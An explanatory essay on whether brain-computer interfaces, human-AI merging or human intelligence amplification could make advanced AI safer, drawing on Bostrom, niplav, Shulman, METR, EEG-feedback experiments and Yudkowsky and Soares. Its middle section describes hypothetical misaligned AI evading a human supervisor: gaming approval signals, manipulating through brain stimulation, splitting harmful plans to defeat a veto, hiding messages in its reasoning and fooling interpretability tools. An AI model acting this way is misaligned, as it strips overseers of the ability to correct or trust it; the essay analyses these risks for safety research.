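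Nobody has explained the limit, so it may not be permanent. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". An interface that got past the limit would have to change how people think, which is much harder than giving them a faster way to send their thoughts.

### Bostrom's case for keeping the computer outside the head

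The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier, in the second chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He was asking whether brain interfaces could lead to intelligence far beyond today's human level. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Implants carry surgical risks, so a healthy person needs a large benefit to justify one.
2. Eyes, hands, voices and ordinary devices already provide most of the benefit without the risk.
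3. The eye alone sends the brain about ten million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them.
4. Pouring in more data would not make people think or learn much faster unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it improved as well.
5. Those parts are most of the brain, and a machine able to do their work would amount to a general AI in its own right.

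Premise 3 has held up well. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of roughly ten million bits per second for the human retina. Premise 4 fits the result of ten bits per second, though Bostrom wrote before Zheng and Meister compiled those measurements. He also doubted that implants could easily transfer ideas between minds, because each brain develops its own way of representing them.

Premise 2 has become stronger since 2014. The external device is now a phone that can hold a conversation and do a day's programming, and it gets better whenever a company releases a new model. An implanted AI assistant would have to be more useful than the same assistant on the user's phone. But the premise is false for people whose eyes, hands or voice don't work, and they are the people who have implants now.

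The AI policy researcher Luke Muehlhauser cited Bostrom's chapter in 2021 as a reply to Musk's claim that Neuralink would help with AI safety. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, objects that the chapter doesn't quite answer Musk. Bostrom argues that interfaces are an unpromising route to superintelligence, whereas Musk wants to use them to make superintelligence safer. A link too weak to make a person superintelligent could, in principle, still help an ordinary person supervise an AI.

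### When AI improves by the same factor

niplav's own objection is aimed at that hope of better supervision. Someone at a keyboard can probably do everything with an AI that someone with an implant can do, including correcting its mistakes and inspecting its inner workings. The implant makes the work faster by some factor. If it doubles a person's speed and the AI then becomes twice as fast or as capable, the advantage is gone. After that, the person needs another doubling, and human brains don't improve on the schedule of computer hardware.

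A supervisor who is twice as fast could still make a difference for a year or two, if those were the dangerous years. niplav's objection is strongest against the idea that a brain link could protect people indefinitely.

The AI's weaknesses at first limit what a team of a person and an AI can do, but as AI improves, the person becomes the limit. Once the AI is better than the person at most of the work, the team spends its time waiting for the person, and rivals who leave people out can overtake it.

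Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a job would take an unaided person 1,000 hours. A share *h* of it needs human attention, and an interface makes the person *b* times faster at that share. The AI does the rest *a* times faster than a person would. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (*h*/*b* + (1 − *h*)/*a*)

Suppose a project would take a person 1,000 hours alone, the person has to do a tenth of it (*h* = 0.1), and the AI works 100 times as fast as the person (*a* = 100). Without an interface, the person's share takes 100 hours and the AI's takes 9, for a total of 109. An interface that doubles the person's speed cuts the total to 59 hours. An AI that could do the whole project itself would need 10 hours.

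| Who does the job | AI 100 times human speed | AI 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI, no interface (*b* = 1) | 9 times faster | 10 times faster |
| Person and AI, interface doubles human speed (*b* = 2) | 17 | 20 |
| Person and AI, interface gives ten times human speed (*b* = 10) | 53 | 92 |
| AI alone | 100 | 1,000 |

Making the AI ten times faster barely helps the team whose human member is twice as fast. That team can never exceed a speed-up of 20, however fast the AI gets, because the person still needs 50 hours. To match the AI working alone, the person would have to become as fast as the AI.

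Even a doubling is a generous estimate for an interface that improves only communication. If a supervisor spends ten minutes reading and thinking and one minute typing a reply, an instant connection would save only one of those eleven minutes.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued in 2005 that computers could have so much more processing power than brains that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, leaving a mind hardly different from a pure AI. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy summarise his argument in a 2015 survey of responses to AI risk. Kurzweil had made much the same point in 2001. According to the survey, he thought connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades.

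De Garis measures importance by processing power, which may be the wrong measure. A driver supplies almost none of the force that moves a car but still decides where it goes. If a person's aims governed the whole system, the person would matter no matter how little of the computing their brain did.

### Could people just set the aims?

The best reply to the bottleneck argument may be that people don't have to keep up with every step an AI takes, just as the head of a company doesn't have to read every email. They could decide what they want and leave the work to the AI. Ten bits per second is plenty for that, since it allows a choice among about a thousand options every second.

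The reply works, but it also removes most of the need for an implant. Suppose a person spends one hour of the 1,000-hour job setting aims, and an AI 100 times faster than a person does the rest. The team finishes in about 11 hours. Doubling the person's speed saves half an hour, and the person could type the instructions without an implant. The interface would matter again if AI became so fast that one hour was a serious delay, but by then doubling the person's speed would not help for long.

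Checking an AI's work is harder to cut down than setting its aims. Xie and Alanwar give an average reading speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, so a 100,000-word report takes about seven hours to read. An AI could produce many such reports in a day. Sending the text straight into the brain wouldn't help if understanding is the slow part. The AI could summarise the reports, but the reader would then be trusting the system they were supposed to be checking. A faster connection also doesn't settle whether an AI would stick to the aims people gave it.

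The illustration also assumes that an AI working alone can do the human share of the work as well as a person. Some decisions may need a person because the law requires one, or because the job is to find out what people want. Removing people couldn't speed up those decisions, so a faster interface would be an advantage over rivals who lacked one.

Another reply is that interfaces may carry intentions that people never put into words. Jiang lists signals that a good implant might pick up, including attention, emotion and the brain's reaction to an error. An AI that detected its user's unease about a plan could stop and ask, even if the user had not yet worked out what was wrong. These signals don't have to pass through deliberate speech, so the ten-bit limit might not apply to them.

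Researchers have taken a first step by decoding inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports tests in which three people with impaired speech imagined saying sentences while software decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the software got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates from 26 to 54 percent. These results are impressive, but the software was decoding language, in sentences the researchers had supplied, which is still far from decoding an unspoken plan.

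Jiang also explains why giving an AI more access to a person's brain can create more work for that person. A word may be active in someone's mind because they are about to reject it, and a person can prepare a movement and then cancel it. An AI that acts on such signals without checking is guessing what the person wants, but if it checks every guess, the person has to confirm each one at human speed. Prediction could still reduce the number of explicit choices a person has to make, as it does when a phone suggests the next word. Unspoken signals therefore look more useful for helping an AI understand people than for helping people match its speed.

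niplav considers a bolder possibility, that an implant might improve thinking itself, for example by letting someone hold eleven items in mind instead of seven. This would raise the limit inside the brain, so Zheng and Meister's objection to a wider cable would not apply. The objection about constant factors still would, and no interface has yet produced such a gain in a healthy person.

### Implant trials and AI progress since 2024

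All of this would matter less if implants were improving faster than AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly the models of Anthropic, a leading AI company, are improving. Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's models, measured on an index of test scores, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

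METR says this estimate is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the whole case. The index covers well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

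METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. People can still be a bottleneck in AI research. Under Thomas Kwa's assumptions, if half of programmers' work isn't coding, even instant coding can at most double their output. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

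Implants have improved too, but more slowly. Neuralink put its first device in a person in January 2024 and got clearance to begin a pivotal trial almost three years later. Paradromics is still running an early feasibility study. Since 2023, speech implants have improved most clearly in accuracy and reliability at home. This has made an enormous difference to the people using them, but the devices are still slower than ordinary speech.

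AI can help here as well, since better software gets more information from the same electrodes. But it can't do much to shorten the wait for long-term results. Finding out whether an implant still works after two years in someone's brain takes two years, whereas a company can test a new AI model in days or weeks.

Implant performance is measured in words per minute and AI performance by an index of test scores, so nobody can calculate how many times faster one is improving than the other. Still, the time it takes to develop an implant is a problem for anyone hoping to keep up with AI. If another company put its first implant in a person today and took as long as Neuralink to reach a pivotal trial, Anthropic's models would in that time make more than five years of progress at their 2024–25 pace, even if they sped up no further.

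## Would a person joined to an AI stay in control of it?

Even a connection fast enough for a person to keep up with AI would not settle whose aims the two were pursuing. This would hardly matter if the person and the AI always agreed, but it would be a problem if the AI were misaligned.

niplav gives a general reason to expect trouble in that case. Whatever an AI's aim is, it can usually get further if nobody can alter the aim or block its actions. A person wired into the system could do both. An AI with different aims therefore has a reason to remove the person, or to leave them in place and make their part meaningless, even if it bears them no ill will. niplav assumes that the AI is a maximiser, which always chooses the action that gets it the most of what it is after. An AI that settled for doing a job reasonably well might tolerate interference, but niplav regards the exact design of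 such a system as an open problem.

### What the person would contribute

People who recommend merging rarely explain what it would involve, so niplav works through several possibilities. In one, the person supplies the values. The AI describes a set of possible outcomes, the interface measures how much the person likes each one, and the AI looks for a way to bring about the favourite.

This gives the AI a reason to seek a high reading, which can differ from a good outcome. The AI could describe something bad attractively and leave out whatever the person would object to. If the link could stimulate the brain as well as read it, the AI might produce the feeling of approval directly. An AI that cared more about the person's real judgement than about the signal would avoid these shortcuts, but that AI would already be aligned. Engineers also couldn't simply copy the values from the person's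 brain. niplav thinks the brain is unlikely to keep ultimate aims separate from habits and from plans for reaching those aims.

A person might also follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and disapprove of suspicious steps, such as an attempt to hide messages in the reasoning. That could help, but it would help much less if the AI thought far faster than the person or used concepts with no human equivalent.

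In another design, developers would find the parts of the system's thinking most likely to go wrong and give that work to a human. In niplav's example, the human does the long-term planning and the AI handles short tasks. An AI that never plans more than an hour ahead would have little use for a plot that takes a year to succeed. This is the most promising of these designs because its safety wouldn't depend on the AI's good intentions.

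Keeping the work divided would be difficult, though. Developers generally train a modern AI as one large network, with no identifiable planning part that an engineer could remove. They also have strong commercial reasons to train it on longer tasks. And the human planner would depend on the AI for much of their information about what was possible, so the AI could influence the plan without writing it.

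niplav suggests a variation in which the AI has no model of human behaviour, and real people supply the predictions of how others will react. An AI that understood people poorly would be worse at manipulating them. But a brain link suits this plan badly, since it would give the AI an excellent source of data on how at least one person thinks.

Finally, the person could have a veto over the AI's actions. niplav expects an AI whose aims differ from the person's to be under strong pressure to remove that veto. The AI could make it ineffective by splitting a harmful plan into steps that each looked harmless, or by asking for approval so often that the person stopped paying attention.

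In *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, Burns explores whether interfaces could allow real-time oversight and faster intervention within five years. A person might be able to send a veto sooner through a direct link than by pressing a button, but would still have to notice the problem first. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes an AI layer between the user's brain signals and any action in the world. A person who sent a veto through that layer would be relying on the same AI they were trying to stop.

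The paper's remedy is fiduciary AI, which would owe its user a duty of loyalty, much as a trustee does. Such a duty could restrain the company selling the device, but it wouldn't make a misaligned system loyal. A cut-off switch that the user could press by hand and the AI couldn't access would be better protection.

### Carl Shulman's objection

These designs work best with an AI that is already on the person's side. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has studied AI risk for many years, made this into an objection in a forum comment that a reader quoted under niplav's essay. Shulman wrote that creating safe AI through a brain interface "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". AGI means AI with general abilities at least as good as a person's. Together with a later comment on the post *We have to Upgrade*, the argument goes roughly like this:

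1. The AI that someone links to is either aligned or misaligned.
2. If it is misaligned, the link gives it access to the person's brain and does nothing to correct its aims.
3. If it is aligned, the person was already safe with it, and it will understand them very well through speech.
4. So as protection against misaligned AI, merging is either dangerous or unnecessary.

Shulman adds that an aligned AI could develop the link later for anyone who still wanted one. This seems right to me as a reply to people who present merging as the way to make superintelligence safe. Musk's description of AI as a third layer of the mind doesn't rebut this argument, because the older layers aren't rival agents with different goals.

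Premise 1 is too simple, however. Developers might have good reason to trust an AI with today's tasks without knowing whether its more capable successor would be safe. Someone linked to the trustworthy model might then do better research on the successor. Shulman allows for this and says any benefit would have to come from better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI. But he expects little enhancement to arrive in time. He thinks the available methods would let people keep up with AGI for at most a few weeks or months, after which human-AI pairs would be "basically AI systems".

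Merging is also riskier than premise 3 suggests, because an AI that was aligned on the day of the operation might not be after an update. A person can stop using an ordinary assistant and lose only a tool, but someone who had come to rely on an AI for part of their thinking might be unable to judge whether the new version was still aligned.

### What write access adds

An AI can already manipulate people through conversation, and a brain link would give it another way to do so. niplav points out that people have long dealt with others trying to mislead them in speech, and evolution probably gave them some defences. A person can distrust the speaker, ask a friend or sleep on the decision. Nothing comparable protects the brain from harmful stimulation, and because the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments, the effects could spread from one function to others.

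Stimulation could also alter the faculties a person would use to notice the influence. Someone who becomes more willing to take a risk because of an argument can go back and look for the flaw in it, but if a device has made them slightly more cheerful, the risk may just seem smaller and the judgement will feel like their own.

Nobody knows which patterns of stimulation would write a given belief into a brain, but a system that both reads and stimulates the brain may not need that knowledge. It could vary the stimulation, record what the person felt or did next, and keep whatever worked. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that adaptive deep brain stimulation for depression already adjusts mood-related circuits in real time, and says no practical obstacle separates stabilising a mood from nudging a decision. I think that understates the difficulty, because shifting a mood is much cruder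 than producing a particular decision. But a crude influence could still matter if it lasted for years.

Even a device with no hidden aim could go wrong in this way. The essay explains that a controller which keeps learning can drift from the behaviour that doctors tested, and neither patient nor doctor can see why it chose a particular pulse. It recommends setting a safe range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths in advance, holding a clinical review if the controller goes outside it, and keeping old versions so that doctors can restore one that worked. These precautions are sensible against harmful doses, but they would do less against a misaligned AI that could achieve its aims through small changes within that range.

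A read-only link is substantially safer because the AI can't stimulate the brain directly, but the AI could still influence the person through a screen or loudspeaker. It could learn which topics frightened or flattered them and choose its words accordingly. niplav imagines an AI that knows a researcher is inspecting its network and changes the network so that the inspection tools seem to show that the AI is suffering. Constantly reading a person's brain may also affect their thinking by itself. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany's view that people who know their thinking is observable will start to censor it.

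### Could brain data show what people want?

The best argument for brain interfaces in AI safety is that they might help alignment research. If brain recordings could teach AI systems about human values before those systems became dangerous, this would avoid Shulman's objection, because the interface would help produce the aligned AI instead of requiring one. niplav credits the researcher Robert Long with examining this idea in a 2021 post.

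A person who rates an AI's answer gives the developer one number, even if they found the answer useful, slightly creepy and too long. Their brain activity might carry some of that detail, and might help an AI learn how people reach a judgement as well as what they decide. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI adapt to each other, likewise says that instructions, ratings and rankings can't capture all the relevant human values, and that researchers often overlook implicit signals.

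Interest in the idea has grown. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which neural signals would help train a model. Thorsten Zander, a professor and co-founder of the company Zander Labs, argues in the podcast episode *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* that access to such signals could make AI much better at understanding what people truly value. He has a stake in this claim, but it can now be judged against some experiments.

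Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp, from ten healthy people in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Each participant looked at 130 AI-generated images based on written descriptions and pressed a button to show whether they were satisfied with each one. The best decoder could tell from the EEG whether a participant was satisfied with about 81 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy peaked one to two seconds before the button press, so it was probably detecting the judgement rather than the finger movement.

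The researchers then used the decoder to decide whether an image needed another attempt. With OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 65 to 92 percent. With the weaker Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 3 to 28 percent. These gains are measured only against first drafts. On every extra attempt, another AI model criticised the image and rewrote the request, which would probably have helped even without brain data.

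The decoder learned from button presses, so those presses defined the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that EEG can partly replace a button, which could help someone unable to press one. They did not test whether EEG reveals preferences that button presses miss.

Robot experiments have used a reaction that the brain produces automatically when someone notices a mistake. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and move it past other objects. With only a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions, the arm's success rate late in training was zero. Adding a reward based on decoded brain signals raised it to 39 percent, compared with 54 percent for a detailed, hand-designed reward. The brain signals were recordings of 12 people watching a robot in an earlier study.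 Because nobody watched the simulated arm itself, the result shows that a noisy brain signal can guide training, but not that the arm learned what those people would have wanted.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a similar method. The success rate was 22 percent without brain signals, 37 percent when they had a moderate weight in the reward, and 14 percent at the heaviest weight tested. Kim had found that a heavier weight worked best. Results varied so much in both experiments that the exact figures are not very reliable, but a developer couldn't assume that giving brain signals more weight always improves performance.

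*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested brain data on ethical judgment, which is closer to the real problem than moving a can. The researchers used fMRI scans of people judging moral and immoral acts to train four small language models. The scans didn't consistently improve the models' answers to ethical questions, compared with training on the questions alone. The models didn't become noticeably more brain-like either. In the largest, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity went from 0.271 to 0.273. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the models were tiny by current standards and the researchers had little brain data.

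### Which wants should count?

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on consumer choice. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, helped forecast which projects would get funding online weeks later. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the participants' own choices but not which projects got funding online.

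*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* reports two more such studies. Forecasts based on people's choices worked better when the laboratory group resembled the internet users demographically, but forecasts based on brain activity still worked when the groups were less alike. So people's brain data can contain useful information that their choices don't.

The explanation in that paper is a problem for anyone hoping to use the method for alignment. It suggests that people share early emotional reactions, while the later weighing up of a decision is more individual. The signal that generalizes best from one group to another would then be the initial attraction people feel before they have thought the matter through. That signal would be useful to an advertiser but may be a bad guide for a powerful AI.

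A brain scan of someone trying to quit smoking might detect a strong, real desire for a cigarette, but the person would still want their AI to help them quit. To know that the wish to quit should override the craving, the AI needs some account of which wants the person endorses on reflection, and a more detailed recording of the craving doesn't provide one. Zhang and colleagues discarded trials in which participants changed their verdict on a second look. That was reasonable for training a decoder, but changes of mind are among the best evidence of a person's considered values.

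People also disagree with one another. Recordings might show that two volunteers sincerely hold opposite views about how to treat animals, but they couldn't show whose view an AI should follow or how to find a fair compromise. Somebody would also have to decide whose brains to record. More data could help by making the conflict clearer, but resolving it takes a moral or political decision.

A reply in the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* argues that the hard part of alignment is making it possible to aim an AI's thinking at all, not helping it understand human values. A very capable system might understand those values perfectly and still pursue something else. Supporters can answer that developers aim current systems by giving them feedback, so better feedback might help developers aim a system as well as describe the target. Nobody has tested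 that with brain data on a powerful model. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* warned that the necessary hardware might arrive after AGI, but still considered unlikely approaches worth exploring at such an early stage.

### Would the person still be there?

Even if the AI is aligned and the link works, the person's values could change. *Position* makes the general point that AI influences what people value while they are trying to teach it their values, and a merge would tighten that feedback loop. The worry is value drift, a gradual change in what someone cares about that they would not have chosen beforehand. Each step might seem fine to a person who had already taken the previous ones.

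Kevin Warwick, an engineer who has had implants in his own body, wrote in 2003 about "cyborg values" that could differ from ordinary human ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the idea in a passage of their survey quoted under niplav's essay. They think connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could substantially change how the brain works, and that even smaller differences might alter the person's values.

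Change isn't always a loss. Education and parenthood also alter people in ways they couldn't have fully approved in advance. Merging with an AI is different because the AI, perhaps with a company behind it, would take part in the change all day. Regular periods with the link switched off would give a person some chance to notice the change, provided they could still think well without the link.

The survey also describes a bleaker possibility that Bostrom raised in 2004. People might hand over one skill after another to external modules that aren't conscious, until they no longer experienced anything. This would require a person to outsource nearly everything, and Bostrom thought people might be pushed to do so because those who adopted such modules could outcompete those who refused. The scenario also assumes that the modules would lack experience, which nobody currently knows how to test.

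The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether the person would survive even if the result were conscious. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she argues that someone who replaces more and more of their brain with artificial parts may at some point cease to exist, leaving someone else with their memories. If being the same person depends on having the same living brain, extensive replacement is fatal. If it depends on a pattern of memories and traits, a person might survive the replacement, but a drastic enough upgrade could break that pattern too. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right. Her doubt is weak for an implant that leaves the brain intact, but much stronger for the deep merge that was supposed to let people match a superintelligence.

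Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that engineers could, in principle, build an artificial extension with the same basic architecture as the brain and let the two integrate gradually. Someone who extended their mind this way might remain roughly human and keep their original values. This is a fair reply to the claim that augmentation must destroy the person.

However, it defends a technology that nobody is close to building. Musk's plan involves a separate AI running in the cloud, and today's language models don't share the brain's architecture. Value drift would also happen gradually, so slow change would protect the person only if they could stop or go back.

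### Émile Torres's charge

Some critics think that a successful merge would be the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Altman has said that people can either fade away or merge with AI. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, argues that humanity would disappear either way, because a digitised person would belong to a different species. Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who wants posthuman beings to replace *Homo sapiens*.

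The argument relies on a particular kind of merge. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, describes uploaded minds that have no bodies, never age and can share memories so freely that the boundaries between individuals blur. Calling them a new species seems fair. But Altman's 2017 essay also counted electrodes and friendship with a chatbot as possible merges. Truthdig says the friendship isn't a true merge, and argues that people could form one team with AI only by becoming digital themselves. That doesn't follow, because a person with electrodes in their head still has a human body and can have human children.

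Torres does have evidence that Altman's hopes go further than electrodes. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. He later signed up with Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve his brain for uploading after his death. But in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people, not entities that replace them. And liking the idea of an upload for himself doesn't mean he wants everyone else to disappear.

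Whether such a future would be a catastrophe depends partly on choice. If some people uploaded themselves and others carried on as before, humanity would not have died out. Torres expects that those who refused, or never got the opportunity, would be enslaved and then go extinct. This applies Altman's warning that without a merge, either people enslave the AI or it enslaves them, to a world where only some people merge. The fear isn't absurd, but a prediction about how powerful digital minds would treat everyone else needs its own argument.

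Torres also asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds ran on. An upload would hardly control its own life if the owner could pause or edit it. Someone with a living brain joined to an AI in a company's data centre would be less vulnerable, but would still need the company's permission to keep thinking in the way they were used to.

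## Would more intelligent humans lower the risk from AI?

Some researchers prefer human intelligence amplification (HIA) by biological means to any kind of merger with AI, partly because it needs no implant. They hope more intelligent people could work out how to make AI safe, or stop others from building it until someone has. They don't expect these people to keep pace with AI.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's plan

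Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI risk, wants humanity to halt AI development and raise human intelligence before trying again. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They bring up HIA in chapter 13 and explain it on the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*

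They think alignment is solvable but far beyond today's researchers, who can't yet tell a real solution from one that only looks good. Alchemists had the same trouble when they believed they could turn lead into gold. Handing the problem to AI wouldn't help, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer. People a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch their own mistakes well enough to get alignment right on the first attempt.

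Proponents of the plan cite general relativity, which Einstein worked out mostly by thinking hard about limited evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. The precedent is impressive, but Einstein also spent his last thirty years on a unified theory that never worked. The plan needs people who can reliably tell when they are right, and even the greatest scientists have not been able to do that.

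The plan also depends on stopping AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment during an arms race, and would need years or decades. They reject augmenting people to compete with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares this to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to race against the Model T. They are very uncertain whether augmentation would work at all, and recommend it as one of several things to try.

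Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent share most people's basic motives. A reader disputed this in the discussion of *New cause area* (2026), a forum post by the HIA advocate Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The reader argued that emotion, tribal loyalty and bias drive people, so a superintelligent human could be even more dangerous than an unaligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's partial answer is to make only modest gains, slowly, and to start with visibly kind people. This could work with adult volunteers, but nobody can tell which embryos will become kind people, and Benson-Tilsen wants any genetic method to be cheap and open to everyone. He has in mind a large number of unvetted people rather than the trusted team that Yudkowsky and Soares envision.

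### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment research before deciding that putting more resources into it wasn't helping. He makes the general case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). His shortest argument is that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce existential risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

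He adapted this from the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to detect status quo bias, a preference for the way things are simply because they are that way. Bostrom and Ord ask people who think raising intelligence would be bad overall whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes has to explain why the present level is the best.

They added a story that makes the bias easier to notice. A poison gets into the water and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a permanent gene therapy that brings them back to normal. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would think people should then damage their own brains to stay at the old level.

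However, the original test only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord accepted that someone could meet that burden, for example by showing that the change itself would be costly or risky. Benson-Tilsen goes further, concluding that HIA would probably help, although he grants that his three steps aren't really a proof.

His first step is also less obvious for AI than for most risks. He believes AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. A less intelligent humanity would probably have taken longer to invent AI, which on his view would at least have delayed the danger. But it might also have been worse at noticing the danger, and it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

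Benson-Tilsen offers another answer to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a sequel that collects reasons why HIA might do harm. Laws, institutions and habits have had time to adjust to people as they are now, and a sudden rise in intelligence could upset them. If so, today's level might be the safest for now, and this would not be a coincidence.

### Do good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones?

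Benson-Tilsen argues that extra intelligence would favour safety, because building an AI that benefits people takes more understanding than building one that does great harm. Similarly, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only someone with a lot of training knows where to cut and what to do next. Safety also depends more on theory and foresight, because someone aligning a superintelligence may get only one attempt, while a company trying to make AI more powerful can learn from failed experiments.

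The point about attempts is the more persuasive half of this argument. Capabilities researchers have far more opportunities for trial and error, which can often make up for a lack of brilliance. A very intelligent person might therefore make more difference in alignment than in capabilities. But researchers who expect to learn most of what they need from weaker, safer systems would see a smaller difference between the two fields.

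More intelligent people might also give everyone else less reason to build AGI. AGI's supporters promise cures for disease, abundant energy and faster science, and Benson-Tilsen argues that millions of geniuses could provide these without the risk of AGI. The hope of curing disease motivates at least one important person, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Amodei started as a biologist and moved to AI because he thought it would eventually do the most to speed up medical research.

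But he has two other reasons for opposing a halt, and a generation of brilliant doctors wouldn't change either of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely.

One commenter on *New cause area* doubted that a shortage of geniuses has anything to do with why people are trying to build AGI. The commenter wrote that people are trying because they think they can, and that they expect AGI to be cheaper, more controllable and available much sooner than genetically enhanced humans. Benson-Tilsen more or less concedes the point in his 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic methods to help, where he presumes that the effect on people's motives is "not very large".

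Benson-Tilsen also hopes that more intelligent AI researchers would understand the danger and stop. He compares this to a pandemic, where someone with a good feel for exponential growth knows to be afraid after the first thousand cases. Researchers who didn't see the danger might still be discouraged if large numbers of obviously more able people told them that AGI was lethal. But the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and other eminent researchers have already given such warnings, and development has continued. Benson-Tilsen accepts that even very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks they find this harder when the danger feels concrete and near.

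### If capabilities research speeds up too

Some of the people produced by human intelligence amplification (HIA) would want to build AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen tries to doubt his own project, and he says that some of the arguments give him pause. He imagines gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius, and assumes that everyone has access, so he can't defend HIA by saying that only careful people would get it.

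He thinks capabilities research can use large numbers of fairly intelligent people, while alignment needs a few extraordinary ones. Newcomers to capabilities research can improve systems that already partly work, run experiments with clear results and combine a new method with many old ones, and many people can do this at once on separate projects. In alignment, he argues, the most important problems will appear only in systems that nobody has built yet, and researchers make progress largely by learning why whole classes of solution fail. Newcomers have to understand most of those failures before they can contribute. His view is too gloomy about alignment as a whole, since many researchers now run experiments on existing models, but it may be right about superintelligence.

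AI companies can also offer money and status. Benson-Tilsen notes that talented people have kept joining them despite loud warnings about AI risk, and children born through HIA would hear the same warnings and get the same job offers.

Regulation might not speed up as much as AI research. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger of AGI, but the work of reaching people, the time people take to change their minds, and the other issues competing for legislators' attention all slow them down. Almost everyone now alive would go through that process with their existing brain. If lawmaking fell behind, researchers could escape control altogether, much as people have found ways around tax and online piracy laws.

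HIA might even distract people from AI risk by starting its own political fight. Something like this happened on a small scale in the replies to *New cause area*, where several early ones were about eugenics and race science and hardly mentioned AI. Benson-Tilsen rejects the comparison with eugenics because he wants parents, not governments, to make the choices. One critic answered that Benson-Tilsen wouldn't get much say in how people used the technology.

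Suppose, to use invented numbers, that at today's pace alignment will take 30 years and dangerous AI will arrive in 20, so alignment comes ten years too late. If HIA makes both fields 1.5 times as fast, alignment takes 20 years and dangerous AI arrives in 13.3. Alignment still comes too late, and people have 6.7 fewer years before dangerous AI arrives.

| Effect of HIA in the illustration | Alignment solved after | Dangerous AI after | Alignment is |
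|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years late |
| Both 1.5 times as fast | 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 years late |
| Alignment 2 times, capabilities 1.5 times | 15 | 13.3 | 1.7 years late |
| Alignment 2 times, capabilities 1.2 times | 15 | 16.7 | 1.7 years early |

Because 30 is 1.5 times 20, alignment finishes first only if its speedup from HIA is more than 1.5 times the speedup for capabilities. A slightly larger speedup for alignment isn't enough, as the third row shows.

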